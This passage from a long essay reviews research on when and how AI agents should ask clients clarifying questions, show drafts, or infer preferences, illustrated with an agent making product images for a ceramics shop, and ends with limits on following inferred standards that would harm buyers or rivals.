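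The *Model Spec* also tells models to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and so avoid trivial questions. This works well for trade standards, since the average buyer and seller both want a green bowl to look green, but badly for taste, since a client may object to hands even though the average shop owner doesn't. However, the document also tells models to take account of a user's history.

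*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on the February 2025 version, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline. OpenAI lets context and user history override guidelines, even without an explicit instruction, so an owner who has ignored the agent's last three questions may have given it a good reason to stop asking. OpenAI last updated the Model Spec in August 2026, and its release notes list no changes specifically about clarifying questions.

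Neither document is evidence of what the models do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target. OpenAI uses the Model Spec to train and test models as well as to describe them.

### How often agents ask

The available tests come from software, office work and general chat, and all of them use simulated users. Wang, Han and colleagues built SpecBench to test how well agents turn a vague software request into a detailed plan. It has 50 projects and 48 simulated users, each with a history of earlier conversations. For each project, the simulated user answers 80 multiple-choice design questions. The agent sees a summary of the history, can ask a limited number of its own questions, usually 5 or 10, and then predicts the user's answers.

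The researchers told agents to stop early only if they were confident about every remaining answer. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, still stopped early in 17% of runs. Having ten questions available instead of none improved its predictions in 61% of cases, compared with 80% for Claude Code. Gemini CLI was overconfident, and it also seems to have made less use of the answers it got.

Claude Code and Cursor CLI nearly always asked as many questions as they were allowed. This was the right thing to do in the prediction task, where there were 80 design choices to predict and questions carried no penalty up to the limit, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a second fault. Their criticism is fairer in another task, where agents wrote a full plan with the user, because further questions brought smaller and smaller improvements.

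The researchers' own agent, Buddy, tries to separate the choices it can infer from those it should ask about. It works as follows:

1. It breaks the plan into separate design choices with four options each.
2. It builds a profile of the user from past conversations, separating facts, mild preferences and firm requirements, with quotations as evidence.
3. It creates three simulated users. One sees the full profile, one sees it with 20% of the entries removed at random, and one sees only a general summary of past conversations.
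4. If all three confidently pick the same option, Buddy adopts it. Otherwise the choice goes on the list of possible questions for the real user.
5. It asks the questions that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, then updates the plan.

In the planning task, Buddy asked fewer questions than any other agent and scored 4.28 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.24 for Claude Code with the same underlying model. The benefit was therefore mainly that it saved the user time.

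For the ceramics shop, an agent could ask three simulated owners whether to use warm grey and consult the real one only if they disagree. This is a practical way to estimate $p$, but agreement can come from the model's defaults as well as from evidence about the client. If the record contains nothing about hands, all three simulated owners may choose whatever most shops do. The agent should therefore require some evidence from this client before it treats a matter of taste as settled.

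### Which gaps matter

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested whether agents ask about the gaps that matter. They took complete instructions for long tasks and removed details about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. To decide what to remove, they had a language model score each detail from 0 to 1 and ranked the details by

$$\text{criticality} \times (1-\text{guessability})$$

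Criticality is how likely the task is to fail without the detail, and guessability is how easily an agent could work it out. Criticality multiplied by the difficulty of guessing closely resembles $L(1-p)$. In the ceramics shop, the need for accurate glaze colour is critical but easy to guess, and the direction of the light is hard to guess but not critical, so neither is worth asking about. Whether to show the aprons on a model is worth asking about because it is both critical and hard to guess.

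The researchers then ran agents several times on each shortened task. They called a gap outcome-critical if the agents always failed, divergent if they succeeded only sometimes, and benign if they reliably worked out the missing detail. This is a better test than asking a model which instructions look vague, because it measures how the gap affects the work. The final collection has 285 shortened tasks across three kinds of work. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model asked a simulated user at least one question.

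| Model | Using software tools | Office work | Repairing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | No figure |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. A fifth of the tool tasks had benign gaps, so GPT-5.2 must have asked a question in most of those too. On the tool tasks, the chance to ask raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 by the same 32 percentage points, though Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions. On code repair, GPT-5.2, the more frequent asker, rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet stayed at 79%.

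Pu and colleagues compare models by improvement per question, which can reward an agent for asking too little. Gemini 3 Pro had the best ratio in office work because it seldom asked, but questions raised its success rate by only 4.8 points. A client wants the agent to keep asking as long as the next question would help enough to justify asking it, even if that lowers the average improvement per question.

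Another experiment comes closer to measuring the value of asking one more question. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of its user and counted the questions it asked over 300 attempts. The last column shows how much being able to ask questions raised the average score for completing parts of the task.

| Description of the user | Questions | Improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|
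| Busy executive, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

Removing the description of the user as a busy executive added 62 questions and 6.6 points. Describing the user as waiting instead added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points. The gains are uneven and come from one model, but they suggest that the first questions helped much more than the later ones. A sentence about the user's time was enough to change the agent's behaviour, so an owner who hates interruptions should tell the agent.

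Vague wording may be harder for agents to handle than a missing detail. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas an omission could prompt them to ask. In the shop's brief, "plain light background" sounds like a complete instruction, so an agent may not notice that it doesn't specify which colour.

These results are limited evidence about clients' taste. Pu and colleagues studied missing facts, such as which file to use, and set aside requests with several valid interpretations. Their simulated user had the original instructions, so it could answer accurately, whereas an owner trying to describe a shade of grey often can't.

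### Questions in a single chat

Sturgeon and colleagues tested a simpler situation, in which a user sends one message that lacks crucial information. They gave 500 such messages to each of 25 models, and another model scored the replies. A reply lost 4 of its 10 points if its questions missed the most important gap.

The average score was 24.2%, and twelve of the older models scored below 10% because they almost never asked. The newest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model, scored 66.9%, but its score fell after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit. Whether a model asks can therefore depend on details unrelated to its knowledge.

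Every message in this test needed a question, so a model could score well by always asking. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against trying to maximise the score. These results and LHAW's suggest that some developers went from models that seldom asked to models that asked too readily, though the two tests differ too much to establish a trend.

### The cost of interruptions

The ten-dollar cost of a question in the shop example is a placeholder, and the real figure could be higher. Pu and colleagues divide the burden of asking into interruption (the effort of switching attention), latency (the time the work spends waiting), and trust (which frequent questions can erode). They don't put a dollar figure on any of these.

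Delay can easily be the biggest drawback of asking. If the agent asks on Friday evening and the owner replies on Monday, the order may miss the start of a sale. The agent can limit the delay by continuing with images that the answer won't affect. The owner's trust depends on what the agent asks as well as how often. Asking about something in the shop's files suggests that the agent hasn't read them, so the agent should look there first, which takes none of the owner's time.

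Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. OpenAI warns in the *Model Spec* that asking people to confirm trivial actions may train them to approve everything automatically. Automatic approval lowers $r$ in the formula above. If an owner has stopped reading carefully by the tenth question and her answer is only 80% reliable, asking annoys her and can't improve on an inference that is 85% likely to be right.

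Some clients would rather see an imperfect draft than answer questions first. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer the most useful immediate reply. A shop owner, for example, may be happy to look through a batch of drafts and say what is wrong with it.

Cheap image generation strengthens that case. When fixing a mistake meant that a photographer had to hire a studio again, the mistake was expensive whoever noticed it. An AI agent can remake forty images for much less, so most of the loss from a mistake may be the owner's time and the delay. If she can reject the batch at a glance with one comment, $L$ might be 40 dollars instead of 200, and the agent should infer whenever it is more than 75% sure. But $L$ is that low only if she looks at the images. If she publishes an image of a bluish bowl without noticing the mistake,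 she will lose money on returns.

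## How to ask: questions, examples and drafts

Suppose the agent has decided to ask the shop owner about the linen aprons. She may answer only two or three questions, so it should choose them carefully. Suppose also that she might want any of four looks, all equally likely: worn or laid flat, each in daylight or in studio light. Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

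where $p_i$ is the probability of look $i$. Four equally likely looks give 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(\theta) - \sum_y P(y)\,H(\theta \mid y)$$

where $\theta$ is the look she wants and $y$ is her answer. "Worn or flat?" splits the looks two and two. Either answer leaves two looks, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question gains 1 bit. "Do you want them worn, in daylight?" splits them one and three. A yes settles everything but has only a one-in-four chance, and a no leaves three looks, or 1.58 bits. On average 1.19 bits remain, so the gain is 0.81.

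A question can also have an unpredictable answer and still be useless. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game Twenty Questions, where the agent must guess a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" is hard to predict, but the agent would be almost certain of it if it knew who the person was, so the question gains about 0.80 bits of information. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as hard to predict, but it would remain so even if the agent knew the name, so that question gains only 0.01 bits. Asking the owner whether the aprons should "look natural" has the same fault, because she might say yes whichever look she wanted.

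Unreliable answers also reduce the information gained. If the owner's descriptions are again right 80% of the time and her judgments of pictures are right 98% of the time, a question that splits the looks evenly gains only 0.28 bits, while showing her one picture of each kind gains 0.86 bits.

Choudhury and colleagues built a system that chooses questions this way. A language model lists possible answers to the puzzle, discards any that conflict with earlier replies, proposes several questions and asks the one with the highest estimated gain. Its success rate in Twenty Questions was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than when the model was simply told to ask questions. Discarding matters because even strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o, often suggested answers that earlier replies had ruled out. An agent should likewise check each look it considers against everything the owner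 has told it.

### Weighting the gain by the cost of a mistake

Information gain treats all uncertainty as equally important. Suppose the agent has no idea whether the owner wants shadows to fall left or right, but a wrong guess would cost her only 4 dollars. There is also a 10% chance, by the agent's estimate, that the pictures have to work in a printed catalogue, in which case remaking them would cost 200 dollars. If the answers are correct, asking about the shadows gains 1 bit and saves 2 dollars on average, while asking about the catalogue gains only 0.47 bits but saves 20 dollars.

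Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the value of information to choose between questions. For each one, the agent imagines the possible answers, works out how good its best action would be after each, and subtracts how good its best action is now:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \text{EU}(a \mid y) - \max_a \text{EU}(a)$$

where EU is the expected usefulness of action $a$. It asks the question with the highest value, provided that this is more than the cost of asking. The researchers tested the rule on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, choosing flights and shopping. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand for each task.

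The calculation depends on accurate estimates. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes three image-making agents that ask questions. One multiplied its uncertainty about each detail by a score for the detail's importance, then asked about the detail with the highest result. It generally did worse than an agent that had no such scores, only written advice to ask relevant, easy questions that reduce its uncertainty and don't repeat earlier ones. The scoring agent sometimes asked whether the picture should contain a cake when the request had already mentioned one. In the shop example, an agent can easily estimate the work of remaking forty images, but not the probability that the owner cares about shadows. It can still use the formula to rule out poor questions without relying on it to rank the good ones exactly.

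### GATE

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) began the practice of having language models interview people about their preferences. The paper called this generative active task elicitation, or GATE, where elicitation means getting a person to reveal or form a preference. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Each person either judged examples GPT-4 had made up, such as the title and summary of an imaginary article, answered yes-or-no questions, or answered open questions about things like their hobbies. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases.

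The study had 388 participants, some of whom wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. GATE gave better predictions than the paragraphs in most comparisons. Its yes-or-no questions gave better predictions on all three topics, though the difference on the loaf-of-bread topic could have been due to chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

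Paragraphs about email addresses made predictions slightly worse than having no information. This may have been chance, but some people had stated rules they didn't hold. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The shop owner who says "off-white" and then rejects it would make the same mistake. An agent can catch such mistakes by showing the client an example that breaks the stated rule.

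Li and colleagues let GPT-4 choose the questions and suggested that later work could add explicit measures of uncertainty. Choudhury and colleagues have since done that, as have Dong and colleagues. Other researchers have tried giving the interviewing model a list of topics, because a model without one can overlook a whole subject.

### ReqElicitGym

The clearest evidence of such an oversight comes from software. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 101 website projects, including online shops, dashboards and job boards. Each project has a short opening request and a full specification. Across all the projects, the differences between the two amount to 632 hidden requirements, which cover interaction (what visitors can do), content (what the pages show) and style (how the site looks).

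The model under test plays the interviewer and asks one question at a time, for up to 20 turns. A language model that has the hidden requirements plays the client, answering relevant questions but never volunteering anything. To check how realistic this client was, the researchers replayed 33 real interviews about a salon and a ski resort. The simulated client agreed with the real interviewees on whether to reveal a requirement at a given moment with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

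The main measure is coverage, the share of hidden requirements that the interviewer uncovers. A second measure rewards asking the useful questions early. If $h_i$ is 1 when question $i$ uncovers something new and 0 otherwise, the score for $n$ questions about a project with $K$ hidden requirements is

$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Suppose a project has three hidden requirements and the interviewer asks four questions. If the first and fourth questions succeed, the timing score is 0.67. If the third and fourth succeed, it is 0.44, although coverage is two thirds in both cases. An interviewer that asks one successful question and then stops gets a perfect timing score of 1.00 but covers only one third of the requirements, so the timing score means little without the coverage.

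The table gives the results for models that asked questions without first reasoning step by step.

| Model | Average turns | Coverage | Timing | Style coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 0.35 | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 0.33 | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 0.24 | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 0.09 | under 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 0.22 | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 0.11 | under 1% |
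| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 0.19 | under 1% |

The number of questions doesn't explain these scores, since GPT-5.2 used nearly every turn but found 13% of the requirements. Letting the models reason before each question raised every timing score, but coverage fell for four of the seven. Most models also held shorter interviews, which can raise the timing score by itself.

The style result matters most for creative work. DeepSeek V3.2 found nearly half of the interaction and content requirements but about 1% of the style requirements. The models may have been bad at eliciting style requirements, or they may not have asked about them.

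### Why the models missed style

A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests that they mostly didn't ask. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, tested an interviewer called OntoAgent on the same 101 projects. OntoAgent works from a three-level checklist. Experts supplied the top-level headings (interaction, content and style). A language model then used descriptions of other websites to add topics under each heading, such as "search", and details to settle under each topic, such as sorting rules. OntoAgent starts with the topics closest to the client's request, reorders them after each answer, and drops a topic when the client shows no interest in it.

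| Interviewer, all using GPT-5.1 | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special guidance | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Short instructions for interviewing | 59% | 51% | 9% |
| A list of common interviewing mistakes | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 74% | 64% | 55% |

Compared with the list of mistakes, the checklist made little difference to interaction and content but more than tripled style coverage. The underlying model was the same throughout, so it could evidently ask about style when told to.

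OntoAgent had some advantages in this test. The three headings on its checklist are the categories used for scoring, and its website descriptions came from the training part of the collection that supplied the test projects. The simulated client also had a definite answer to every relevant style question, which a real client may not. The result is therefore good evidence that agents overlook style requirements a client could state, but the test did not cover requirements she could recognise only on sight, such as a particular grey.

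Even so, the remedy takes little work. An agent that makes product images can keep a checklist of light, camera angle, background, props, crop and people, and go through it before every new kind of order. It should ask only about points that neither the record nor trade convention settles. OntoAgent's results also suggest that such a list can get too long. Building OntoAgent's list from 15 sample projects of each type instead of five raised total coverage from 69% to 73%, but with 20 the interviewer got worse at asking the useful questions early.

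### Writing the requirements out

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 341 games, small apps and websites. The opening requests average 13 tokens, and the full documents behind them average 193 separate requirements. The model questions a simulated client, then writes its own requirements document. Each of the client's requirements scores 1 if the model's document includes it, 0 if it is missing and −1 if the document contradicts it, and the final score is the average. The paper doesn't report style separately, so it is unclear whether these models ask about it without a checklist.

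The researchers based three types of client on records of real developers working with coding agents. The expert gives precise answers, the vague client speaks in generalities, and the mind changer changes her requirements as the work goes on.

| Model | Expert | Vague client | Mind changer | Productive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 28% |
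| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 33% |

The last column gives the share of questions that settled at least one requirement, averaged over the three types of client. Of these models, Gemini asked the most productive questions but wrote the worst documents. It usually stopped after two or three rounds with every type of client, while GPT-5.6 Sol continued for 14 or 15 rounds with vague clients. The easiest questions tend to come first, so an agent that stops early can have a high success rate and still settle few requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the best documents when it asked no questions, so it was probably better at inferring requirements it hadn't asked about. But it may have had an advantage because the same model played the client.

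The mind changer often revealed useful information only after several rounds. An agent that asks all its questions at the start of a job will miss these later changes, so it should save one question until the first image is finished.

The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol build the software from three starting points: the client's short request, a document the model wrote without asking any questions, and documents it wrote after questioning the client.

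| Type of project | Short request | Document without questions | Document after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Small apps | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Websites | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Writing out the requirements helped even though the client had added nothing, probably in part because the model had to specify details it would otherwise have skipped. The extra effort spent on the task may also have helped, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. For apps and websites, the questions then helped more than the requirements document had.

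An image agent can copy this by writing a full description of the pictures before making any. For example, it can expand "Linen apron, plain light background" into a paragraph that specifies how the cloth hangs, where the light comes from and how much of the frame the apron fills. The agent can then see which choices are guesses and decide which to ask about, though its guesses about the owner's taste are no better than before.

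### Clients who have no answer yet

Some questions fail because the client hasn't formed a preference. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) presents CoPref, a model of how people form preferences while talking to an agent. It borrows three categories from the economics of consumer information. People can state a preference about a search feature when asked. They need to see examples to form a preference about an experience feature, and they need an explanation to form one about a credence feature. The table applies these categories to the aprons.

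| Kind of feature | What the client needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Which aprons belong to the spring range |
| Experience | Examples | How the cloth should hang |
| Credence | An explanation | Whether to use a wider colour range, which shows dyes better on some screens but looks dull in some older programs |

In CoPref, the client starts with preferences about only a few features. Each message from the agent can add preferences about others, but only if it presents the feature in the right way. For example, the client forms a preference about how the cloth should hang when shown two aprons that hang differently, but not when simply asked about it.

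Saracay and colleagues checked the idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. People then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation. Some may have answered only because the form prompted them to, and the study didn't check whether the preferences lasted. Gender was the only feature for which everyone made the same choice among the three options, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what to ask and what to show. If the owner answers "I'm not sure", the agent should switch to pictures instead of rewording the question.

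The researchers then built CoShop, a shopping test with simulated customers that follow the CoPref rules. Each customer has one target item in a catalogue of clothes, films or books. The agent has five turns of conversation, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the customer picks the target. The customer judges the recommended items only by the preferences it has formed so far.

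No agent succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three catalogues. The agents struggled more with learning the customer's preferences than with searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences from the start, but succeeded only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them in conversation. No agent elicited more than 54% of the preferences on average. GPT-5.2's best result was 56%, for clothes. The right item was among its five recommendations 65% of the time, so about 9% of the time the customer was shown the right item and chose another.

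Customers learned so little because the agents asked questions and showed examples but hardly ever explained anything. The agents tended to describe items by features customers had already mentioned, so the examples taught them nothing new. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked customers to confirm something they had already said, and it stopped after two turns in 37% of its conversations. The older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini used all five turns and had the best average across the catalogues, at 36%. When the researchers replaced its item descriptions with complete ones, its average rose to 46%.

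That last gain comes partly from the simulation's rules, under which a customer forms a preference about every feature the agent mentions in the right way. A real client wouldn't absorb dozens of features at once. The researchers also assigned the categories from purchase statistics, with some strange results. For example, the author's name is a credence feature for every simulated reader, although most real readers can name an author they like without a technical explanation. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about real clients, but the conversations do show agents relying on questions where people would need something else. Another shopping test, *AcCoRD* (2026), also gives some of its simulated users "triggered" preferences, for niche options they probably wouldn't have thought of themselves.

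A commission is harder than either test in one respect, because the right picture isn't in a catalogue and the agent has to make the examples itself.

### What drafts and comparisons add

A question can only cover something the agent has thought of, but a draft shows the client everything the agent took for granted, and she can object to any of it, as the owner did with the hands. A draft also shows how features combine. She might like both daylight and creased linen, but find that daylight makes the creases look like dirt.

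When a client approves or rejects a single draft, the agent has to guess why. A paired comparison, like the mugs with and without a hand, narrows down the reason if the two pictures differ in only one respect. But each pair tests only one difference, and a client would lose patience with a dozen pairs.

An agent can learn more at once from contrasting variants. If it shows the owner three pictures of an apron, one worn, one laid flat and one on a hook, it can gain up to 1.58 bits from her choice. But the pictures differ in many ways, so the agent learns which direction she prefers without learning exactly why. It makes sense to begin with contrasting variants and use pairs later for the details. The agent should always allow the answer "none of these". Otherwise an owner who wants a fourth arrangement will pick the least bad of the three, and the agent will record a preference she doesn't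 have.

Research on image generation has mostly tested asking questions rather than showing drafts. In the study by Hahn and colleagues, three agents each saw a short description of a hidden target picture and could question a simulated client about it for 15 turns. People then ranked four pictures, one from each agent and one made without any questions, by how close they came to the target. The researchers report that an agent's picture came first more than 80% of the time, compared with the 75% expected by chance when three of the four pictures come from agents. The table shows how often the picture made without questions came first, which would be 25% of the time by chance.

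| Collection of target pictures | Closest in content | Closest in style |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 18% | 10% |
| Photographs and cartoons with detailed descriptions | 22% | 16% |
| Artistic and design scenes | 13% | 3% |

The questions therefore helped more with style than with content, and they helped most in design work. This supports the view that clients can describe the style they want if agents ask about it. But the simulated client had a detailed description of the target picture, while the shop owner may have no picture in mind.

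Hahn and colleagues also surveyed 143 people who regularly use image generators. 55% said that repeatedly having to revise their requests frustrated them often or very often, and 91% thought clarifying questions could help, though they were rating a proposed feature and could only say what they expected. The proposal also included an editable chart of what the agent assumes will be in the picture and how likely each item is, such as a 35% chance of a fork on a breakfast table. The chart falls between a question and a draft because it lets the client correct an assumption before the agent has made anything.

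The best-known evidence for showing several drafts at once comes from a 2010 experiment on parallel prototyping by Steven Dow and colleagues. Novice designers made web adverts. Some received criticism after each draft, while others made several drafts before receiving any. The second group's drafts were more varied, and their adverts attracted more clicks and higher ratings from experts. One explanation is that people who get comments on a single draft keep repairing it when a different idea would work better. The experiment measured the quality of the adverts, not how well the designers understood a client's taste, so it is only indirect evidence for showing clients contrasting drafts. It does suggest that an agent shouldn't spend its first three rounds refining one idea.

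### When the first draft shapes the preference

A draft can also influence the preference it is meant to reveal. If the first apron the owner sees is on a hook, she may judge all later pictures by it and come to think of the hook as her own idea. In a monthly order the effect could last, because an approved hook is recorded and appears in every later batch.

There is little direct evidence on how strong this effect is in commissions from AI agents. Li and colleagues looked for something similar by comparing the final judgments of people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph. They found no sign that the interviews had shifted people's judgments, which is mildly reassuring about questions. But they compared groups, so shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out. Participants also didn't see drafts of anything they had ordered, and a finished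 picture seems more likely to influence people than a question about hobbies.

A draft's influence on the owner isn't always harmful. Saracay and colleagues draw on the view, from research, that people often construct preferences while choosing instead of retrieving existing ones. If the owner had no view on hooks, a draft can't distort one, and she may be glad to get a good idea. The danger is that the agent mistakes her passing reaction for a settled standard.

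The order of the pictures can help it tell the difference. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that the owner really prefers aprons laid flat, in which case she would choose that picture 95% of the time. Otherwise she has no preference, and she picks whichever picture she sees first 70% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the preference is real after she chooses the flat apron:

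| Position of the flat apron | Probability of a real preference |
|---|---|
| First | 0.58 |
| Second | 0.76 |
| First on one occasion, second on another | 0.81 |

The figures are invented, but the advice holds whenever people favour what they see first. The agent should put the version it expects her to choose in second place, so that choosing it is stronger evidence of her preference. If people instead favour the picture they saw last, the agent should show that version first. An agency with many clients could find out which position they favour by randomising the order and counting how often they choose the first picture.

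Rough drafts should also help, since a client is less likely to treat a quick sketch as finished work. But a draft can be too rough for its purpose. A client can decide from a sketch whether to show a garment worn or laid flat, but needs an accurate picture to judge the colour of linen.

### Questions and samples for the aprons

For the shop's first order of forty apron pictures, the agent could proceed as follows:

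1. It writes a full description of the pictures and marks each choice as coming from the record or as a guess. Warm grey is in the record. How the aprons are displayed is a guess, and an expensive one to get wrong.
2. It sends the owner one message with two questions she can answer from memory: which aprons are in the spring range, and whether any of the pictures will appear in print. It also explains that undyed linen is close in colour to her usual grey, so a slightly darker shade would make the edges clearer.
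3. The same message includes three rough pictures of one apron: worn, with the model's hands out of the frame, then laid flat, then on a hook. She can pick one or say "none of these", in which case the agent tries other arrangements without asking her to describe what she wants.
4. If she picks the worn apron, it sends two versions that differ only in the hands. The record says she prefers product shots without hands but leaves open whether that covers clothing. The agent expects her to choose the version without them, so it shows that one second.
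5. It finishes one picture in accurate colour on the darker grey and waits for her approval before making the other thirty-nine.
6. It records her choices together with the pictures she turned down and the order in which she saw them.

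## When an agent should not silently follow an inferred standard

Under the rule for asking, an agent weighs the burden of a question against the client's own losses and ignores everyone else's. The agent may be 99% sure that the shop owner wants a standard that hurts buyers, a rival or another client. She may never complain about it, so an agent following the rule would carry on without asking. The agent therefore also has to consider whom the standard would harm, and whether the owner is entitled to decide for them.

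### Models of only one skin colour

Suppose the shop has sold aprons for a year, and every picture of someone wearing one shows a white model. This could be an accident, perhaps because the photographer always hired the same friend, or because an image generator tends to draw white people when the prompt doesn't mention skin colour. But even if the owner does prefer white models, the agent shouldn't add that preference to its record and follow it every month without telling her.

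Customers who never see anyone like themselves in the shop's pictures may conclude that the shop isn't for them. A photographer's habit ends when the shop hires someone else, but an agent can keep repeating it in 480 images a year. In 1991, a US federal appeals court let a lawsuit proceed against The New York Times that claimed its housing adverts had shown almost no black models for twenty years. Housing law doesn't apply to pictures of aprons, but the case shows that a long series of pictures can exclude people even if no single picture does.

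The agent can leave skin colour out of its record, vary the models by default and tell the owner in one line that it has done so. She may have a good reason to object, such as modelling the aprons herself or selling mainly in a country where most customers look alike. The agent should accept such a reason without a lecture, because she knows her customers and answers for the shop's public image. If she says that black models would attract the wrong customers, the agent should decline to choose models on that basis and offer to show the aprons laid flat instead.

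The agent can test an inferred standard by asking itself whether the client would confirm it if it were stated plainly. The owner would confirm "warm grey backgrounds", but she might be shocked to read "white models only".

Variety can also mislead. A page about the people who work at the pottery should show those people.

### Pictures that flatter the product

Suppose the owner has approved two years of pictures in which the glaze looks deeper and glossier than it is. Her approvals are strong evidence of what she likes, and the law also gives past dealings more weight than trade custom. But that rule is for deciding what a client and a supplier owe each other, and the people who buy the bowls never agreed to it.

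The US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception covers claims and omissions that are likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that could affect a decision such as whether to buy. A picture can count as such a claim, even if the seller didn't intend to deceive anyone. A 1970 case concerned Campbell Soup adverts in which glass marbles at the bottom of the bowl pushed the vegetables to the surface. The adverts showed real soup but suggested it had more vegetables than a buyer would find.

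By this standard, soft light and a tidy background are fine because they don't mislead anyone about the bowl. Changing the glaze colour could mislead buyers, and so could drawing too small a spoon beside a mug, which makes the mug look bigger.

The agent should still ask before it corrects anything, because it has seen only photographs and the owner has held the bowl. Her camera may dull the glaze, in which case the brighter picture is the accurate one. The agent should ask about the product, not her preference, with a question such as "Which of these is closer to the bowl in daylight?" If she says the bowl is duller but the bright version sells better, the agent should decline to brighten the picture. It can offer a close-up of the real texture instead.

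### A competitor's look

Suppose most of the pictures the owner has saved come from one rival pottery, and her edits keep moving her shop's images towards the rival's style, with dark wood and low sun from the left. The agent infers, probably correctly, that she wants her shop to look like the rival's. If the agent copies the style too closely, buyers may confuse the two shops, the rival may lose sales, and its lawyers may contact the owner.

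Trade dress is the legal term for the look of a product or its packaging when customers recognise the maker by it. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (Malarz, Manjak and colleagues, 2025) points out that people recognise a Coca-Cola bottle by its shape and a BMW by its grille, even without a logo. Image generators can reproduce such features even when the prompt doesn't name the brand. The researchers wrote 1,759 prompts for 12 famous brands, and many of the prompts only hinted at the brand with words such as "German car". A vision model matched each picture to one of the brands or to none. The average score for brand presence was 0.49 for the oldest generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and between 0.73 and 0.75 for the three newest.

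The researchers kept only prompts that tended to produce the brands, so these scores don't show how often an ordinary prompt would produce them. But they suggest that an agent can't avoid copying just by leaving out a name. A small pottery is probably too obscure for a generator to imitate from memory, so the main risk is that the agent gives the generator the rival's photographs as examples.

There is a good argument for letting the owner have the look she wants, since anyone can use wood and daylight in a photograph and sellers of handmade pots have always borrowed from one another. The agent can tell her that many of her saved pictures come from one rival shop and ask what she likes about them. If she likes the low sun, it can combine that with her own warm grey. It should decline to copy a particular photograph, or to match the whole look so closely that customers would mistake one shop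 for the other. To check, it can compare each new image with both shops' pictures and see whether the closest match is the rival's.

### Another client's confidential work

Suppose an agency uses the same agent for the ceramics shop and for a larger pottery. The larger pottery has paid for private tests, which show that mugs sell better when they're shown with steam rising from them. Steam would probably help the shop too, but the agent shouldn't use what it learned from the tests.

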